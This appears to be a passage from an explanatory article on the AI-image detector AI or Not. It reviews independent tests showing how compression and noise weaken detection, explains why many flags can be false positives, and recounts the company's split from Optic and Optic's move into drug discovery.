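Unlike Optic's NFT engine, AI or Not could not search for a stored original, so it had to judge each image from its pixels alone.

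Engineers usually build such a classifier from a large collection of images whose origin they know. A neural network estimates the probability *p*, between 0 and 1, that each image is AI-made. The training software computes a penalty, typically −log *p* for an AI image and −log(1 − *p*) for a real one. An estimate of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01 if the image is AI-made and 4.6 if it is real. The software adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers don't specify which features the network should use. Optic kept its algorithm private, but said publicly that it compared images with the known patterns and artifacts of AI models, which fits this approach.

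Many of the patterns that help detect AI images are too faint to see. Image generators often build a picture by enlarging a small internal grid, which can leave a regular texture, while cameras leave traces such as sensor noise. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who now runs AI or Not, said in *5 Q’s with Anatoly Kvitnitsky, CEO of AI or Not* (Kertai, 2025) that the tool compares an image's pixel patterns with those in photos from iPhones or Canon cameras.

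Compression destroys much of this evidence. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones, often to zero, because people barely notice them. Shrinking a picture has a similar effect, since it averages neighboring pixels. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier has lost much of the detail it learned to use. Engineers can train the network on compressed images too, which pushes it toward coarser clues, but fewer of those survive.

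### Bellingcat's test

PetaPixel tried the tool on seven pictures. The tool classified three correctly and returned "I don't know" for an AI image of the actor Tom Hardy as James Bond. It got the other three wrong, including an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump kissing Anthony Fauci, the former American health official. Optic promised to detect only images that came entirely from the generators on its list, which may excuse some of these failures, but PetaPixel thought the tool should have been able to detect the Trump picture.

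Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public images and data, ran a much larger test in September 2023. Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* gives these results:

| Images | Number | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney images, original files | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Photos by a Bellingcat contributor | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition photos | 20 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
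| Renaissance paintings | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract paintings | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Film stills | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Animation stills | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Video game screenshots | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney photorealistic images, compressed | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Midjourney drawings and paintings, compressed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Real photos, compressed | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Real paintings, compressed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
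| Midjourney images with watermarks | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The uncompressed real images add up to 110, although Bellingcat said it used 100. If the breakdown is right, the tool wrongly flagged 7 of 110, or about 6%. Six of those seven were winners or honorable mentions in a *Canadian Geographic* photography contest. They tended to be very sharp and detailed, with striking colors, and several had unusual lighting. The tool was wrong about 30% of the prize-winning photos and none of a contributor's everyday photos, so the error rate a user can expect depends on the kind of photos they check.

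For the compression test, Bellingcat reduced ten of the Midjourney images from 1.2–2.2 megabytes each to 300–500 kilobytes. Seven then passed as real. Of the 14 compressed photos and photorealistic images, the tool labeled 13 human-made and was inconclusive on the other. Of the six compressed drawings and paintings, it labeled five AI-made. Its answers followed the style of the picture and had almost nothing to do with where it came from, so Bellingcat was too generous in concluding that the tool still worked well on compressed *real* images. Twenty images is a small sample, but this is the pattern one would expect if compression had removed the useful signal and the network was classifying pictures by their general look.

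The visible watermarks did not make the tool less accurate, probably because a watermark covers some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. This helped investigators, who often get images with a channel's logo on them. But those images have usually also been compressed by a messaging app, and Bellingcat thought the failures on compressed files considerably reduced the tool's value for its kind of work.

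### Why half the flags can be wrong

In Bellingcat's main test, about half the images were AI-made, and 100 of the tool's 107 flags were right. Most collections of images contain a much smaller share of fakes. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, 5% of them AI-made, with a tool that flags every fake and 6% of real images. The tool would flag all 50 fakes and 57 of the 950 real pictures, so slightly more than half of its 107 flags would be wrong.

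More generally, if *a* is the share of images that are AI-generated, *c* is the share of those that the tool catches, and *r* is the share of real images it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are wrong is *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *ca*]. If only 1% of images were fake, about 86% of the same tool's flags would be wrong.

The tool in the example gives the right answer for 943 of the 1,000 pictures, so its maker could fairly advertise 94% accuracy. Optic's 95% figure could therefore have been true but little help to a user deciding whether to believe a flag.

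### The test on human art

*Organic or Diffused* (2024), a University of Chicago study, gave Optic's detector a harder test on art. The researchers collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, watercolor and photography. They used a captioning program to describe some of them and gave the descriptions to five image generators, which produced 350 AI images with similar subjects and styles. They counted scores above 60% as AI and scores below 40% as human, and left out the few in between.

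Optic's detector was 90.67% accurate overall, missing only 1.15% of the AI images but wrongly flagging 24.47% of the human art. At those rates, if 5% of a collection were AI images, more than four in five flags would be wrong. A wrong flag can lead to an artist being publicly accused of cheating. The wrong flags were avoidable, since a rival detector from the company Hive flagged none of the human art and missed 3.17% of the AI images.

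The study's compression result seems to contradict Bellingcat's, because Optic's detector still caught 97.98% of the AI images after heavy JPEG compression. The study used mostly art, which may explain part of the difference, since Bellingcat's compressed AI drawings and paintings had not fooled the tool either. It can't explain all of it, because 50 of the AI images imitated photography and the detector missed only about seven images in total. Optic may have retrained the detector on compressed images between the two tests. A detector that leans toward calling everything AI, as this one did with human art, also catches compressed fakes more easily.

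Other changes lowered the detection rate more. Random noise that a viewer would hardly notice cut it from 98.85% to 52.63%. Glaze, a program that makes tiny changes to artists' pictures to protect their style from imitation, cut it to between 58% and 63%.

### Where detection stands in 2026

These results are for versions that AI or Not has long since replaced. Kvitnitsky told Kertai that the company updates its models several times a week and combines results from several models into a confidence score. The tool now also covers text and video.

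The best recent outside test comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 authentic news images about the Iran war and had AI tools edit each one twice. One edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, and the other changed the meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike. AI or Not caught all 15 images whose meaning had been changed, the best result of the five detectors, and wrongly flagged one of the 15 originals. With only 15 originals, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

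It also flagged 87% of the lightly edited pictures. Whether these were mistakes depends on what the user wants to know. AI had processed the pictures, but the events in them were real, and someone who wanted to deny those events could cite the tool's result. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, pointed out in a February 2024 guide based on tests of Optic's detector and others that phones such as the iPhone already use AI to improve their pictures. This makes it harder to separate AI images from ordinary photographs.

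AI or Not now claims 98.9% accuracy, based on its own evaluation on a public academic dataset. In July 2026, AI or Not (2026) announced that it had caught all 103 unaltered images from Meta's generator and 100 of 102 that were cropped or tampered with. If that holds up, the tool is much more robust than when Bellingcat tested it. But the company ran the test itself and included no real images, so the test couldn't measure false positives. The announcement also cites a Reuters analysis as independent support. According to Hiru News' *Meta’s AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026), Reuters tested Meta's own detector, which failed to verify 55% of 40 Meta images after cropping. This is evidence of a weakness in Meta's watermark, but it doesn't show how accurate AI or Not is.

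Freely available detectors do worse. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, ran 16 detection methods, without retraining them, on 2.6 million images. The best averaged 75% accuracy. On images from newer generators such as Midjourney v7 and Firefly v4, average accuracy was 18% to 30%, so most fakes passed as real. A commercial service that retrains every few days should do better, and AI or Not's NewsGuard results suggest that it does. Still, the five detectors in the NewsGuard test disagreed on 35 of 45 images, so a flag from any one of them is weak proof by itself, but it is a reason to look for the picture's source.

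### Handing over the detector

Doronichev was looking at another field before Bellingcat published its test. At a TED conference in Vancouver, probably in April 2023, he met Artem Cherkasov, a professor of drug discovery at the University of British Columbia who was working on a prostate cancer drug. Cherkasov told him that one of his earlier projects had screened 2 million compounds. He said chemists could now choose from libraries of about 40 billion made-to-order compounds, and he had no idea how to search them all.

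In mid-2023 Doronichev presented three uses for Optic's technology to David Thacker, a partner at Greylock, one of the seed investors. Detecting copied art had paying customers, and detecting AI-generated content was in a trial with banks. He added drug discovery almost as an afterthought, saying it sounded "completely crazy." Thacker told him to choose that one. The first two made more business sense, but only the third visibly excited Doronichev, and Thacker thought startups usually ran out of stamina before money. Doronichev, who told the story to Business of Biotech, said the advice shocked him and took him some time to accept. He told his other investors about the change around the end of 2023.

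Doronichev may have given the fall of the NFT market more weight later, since the first main chapter of The Biotech Startups Podcast's *Why Drug Discovery Takes 15 Years* (2025) is titled "OPTIC's Market Collapse and AIorNot Spinout." A collapse in NFT trading would explain why he stopped working on copied art, but not why he gave up AI detection, where demand was growing. Kvitnitsky told Decential that use of AI or Not had risen 100-fold since the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023. Doronichev's stronger interest in medicine is the best available explanation for why he gave up AI detection.

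Kvitnitsky, who took over AI or Not that month, had invested in startups at Amex Ventures and had a background in data, risk and compliance. He met Doronichev in San Francisco. He planned to tackle election misinformation and to sell identity checks that help companies catch money launderers, a market closer to the trial with banks than to NFTs.

The terms of the spinout do not appear to be public, including whether Optic kept a stake. Decential still called AI or Not Optic's tool when Kvitnitsky took over, but Takahashi reported in *AI or Not raises $5M to stop AI fraud, deepfakes and misinformation* that it raised $5 million as a separate company in January 2025, so the spinout probably happened between those dates. Foundation Capital led the round, and the company then had seven employees and had served more than 250,000 users, according to Kowatek's repost of the full article, which does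 not mention Optic or Doronichev.

### From images to molecules

To search molecules with its image engine, Optic needed a new way to turn each molecule into a list of numbers. It trained a network to give similar numbers to compounds with similar biological activity, using BindingDB, a public database that records which small molecules bind to which proteins. It then indexed a library of 40 billion compounds from the chemical supplier Enamine. A researcher could enter a known drug and search for molecules likely to act on the same protein but with a different structure, which might avoid an existing patent. Optic measured structural difference with the Tanimoto score, the number of chemical features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has, and looked for scores below 0.4. Adapting the search was easier than predicting biological activity. Optic could recognize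 a copied ape image by its resemblance to the original, but it had to predict the activity of untested molecules from a database that Doronichev put at only about 10 million data points.

Laboratory work therefore had to follow each search. By late 2024 Optic had 13 drug programs, about half of them with academic partners, and none had reached human trials. It owned two outright, for obesity and Parkinson's disease. It had also built a newer model that started from a protein's sequence and worked on different principles from the image engine. By then Doronichev had noticed that finding promising molecules was a crowded field, and that finding them faster saved little because most of the time and money went into clinical trials. He was already adding tools for investors.

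In 2026 those tools are BIOPTIC's main public product. Its AI agents search the web in many languages for drug candidates that investors or large drug companies might want to buy or license, including ones mentioned only in local news in China or Brazil, and check whether each fits the client's criteria. *Hunt Globally* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026), which Doronichev co-wrote, reports a score of 79.7% on a measure that combines how many suitable drugs the agent finds with how many of its suggestions are right. The best general-purpose AI system tested scored 59.2%. The company designed both the agent and the test, and the rival systems date from early 2026. In *LLM-Based Agent for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (2026), the team also reports that a biotech fund's analysts cut the time for a competitor analysis from 2.5 days to about three hours.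 They call this a 20-fold saving, but in eight-hour working days it is closer to seven-fold. Conference organizers still introduce Doronichev as the founder of a drug-discovery company, though most of what BIOPTIC now shows the public is for finding drugs that others have discovered.
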